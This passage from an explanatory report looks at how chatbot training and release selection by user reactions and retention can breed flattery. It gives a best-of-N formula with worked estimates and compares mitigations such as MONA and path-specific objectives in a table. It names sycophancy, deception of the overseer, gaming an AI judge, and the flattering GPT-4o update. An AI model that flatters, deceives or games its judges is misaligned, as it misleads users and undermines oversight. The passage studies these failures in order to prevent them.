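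### Using reactions only for diagnosis

User reactions can help engineers find faults even if they are never used in the reward. For example, if thumbs-down clicks rose on answers to medical questions, engineers could read a sample of those conversations, identify the problem and write a test for it. They could then correct the model with examples that experts have checked. Keeping user reactions out of the reward gives up a cheap source of training data, and this way of correcting the model takes more staff time.

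Users rarely report flattery they enjoy or false claims they believe, so a company that relies on complaints would also have to audit conversations that got a thumbs-up.

The incentive returns if the company then picks its releases by A/B test. Shapira and colleagues proved a formula for best-of-N selection among a model's replies:

change in a trait = N × Cov(trait, rank^(N − 1))

Here, rank is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the given one. The trait becomes more common if it is concentrated among the top-scoring replies, whatever the reason. The same reasoning applies to selecting among whole versions of a chatbot, scored by how many users return.

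Suppose a company tests five versions for each release and picks the one with the most returning users. Even if the correlation between how much a version flatters and how many users return is only 0.3, and both follow bell curves, the chosen version will on average be 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one. If each round starts from the last chosen version and the new versions vary as much as before, flattery rises by about 5 standard deviations over 15 releases.

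Using return visits only to reject bad versions would weaken this effect. If the company rejected the fifth of versions that scored lowest on return visits and chose among the rest on unrelated grounds, flattery would rise by about 0.1 standard deviations per release, or 1.6 over 15 releases. The company could also choose by a measure of quality that doesn't depend on use, such as expert reviews.

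A company can't assume that testing for retention will remove content that upsets people. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Influence that stops paying | Influence that can still pay | Information needed | Commercial cost |
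|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Changing a protected state to earn later reward | Changes to unprotected states, and exploiting existing weaknesses | Which states to protect, and how users would change by default | Up to 15% more training time in a simulation |
| Preference-shift penalty | Moving tastes far from the baseline | Changes that the baseline allows or the user model misses | A baseline and a good model of users | 30% less engagement in a simulation |
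| MONA | Setting up rewards for later steps | Flattery or deception within one step, including of the overseer | Reliable forecasts of what each action will lead to | Loss of good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Different judges | Pleasing the user at once, or pleasing only one group | Flattery that all groups enjoy, slow changes in standards, gaming an AI judge | Surveys, ratings from several groups, or sound principles | Expensive data; small changes in use in the feed experiment |
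| Reactions for diagnosis only | Training replies to win clicks | Selecting versions by approval or use | Independent measures of quality | Slower improvement and more expert work |

Developers can combine most of these designs, but they need to choose ones that address the specific fault. Many users liked the flattering GPT-4o update as soon as they read its replies, so MONA, or a path-specific objective that protected users only from later dependence, would still have rewarded the flattery. An AI judge with a clear rule against sycophancy might have caught it during training, but if it hadn't, OpenAI would still have had to reject a version that had done well in its A/B test.
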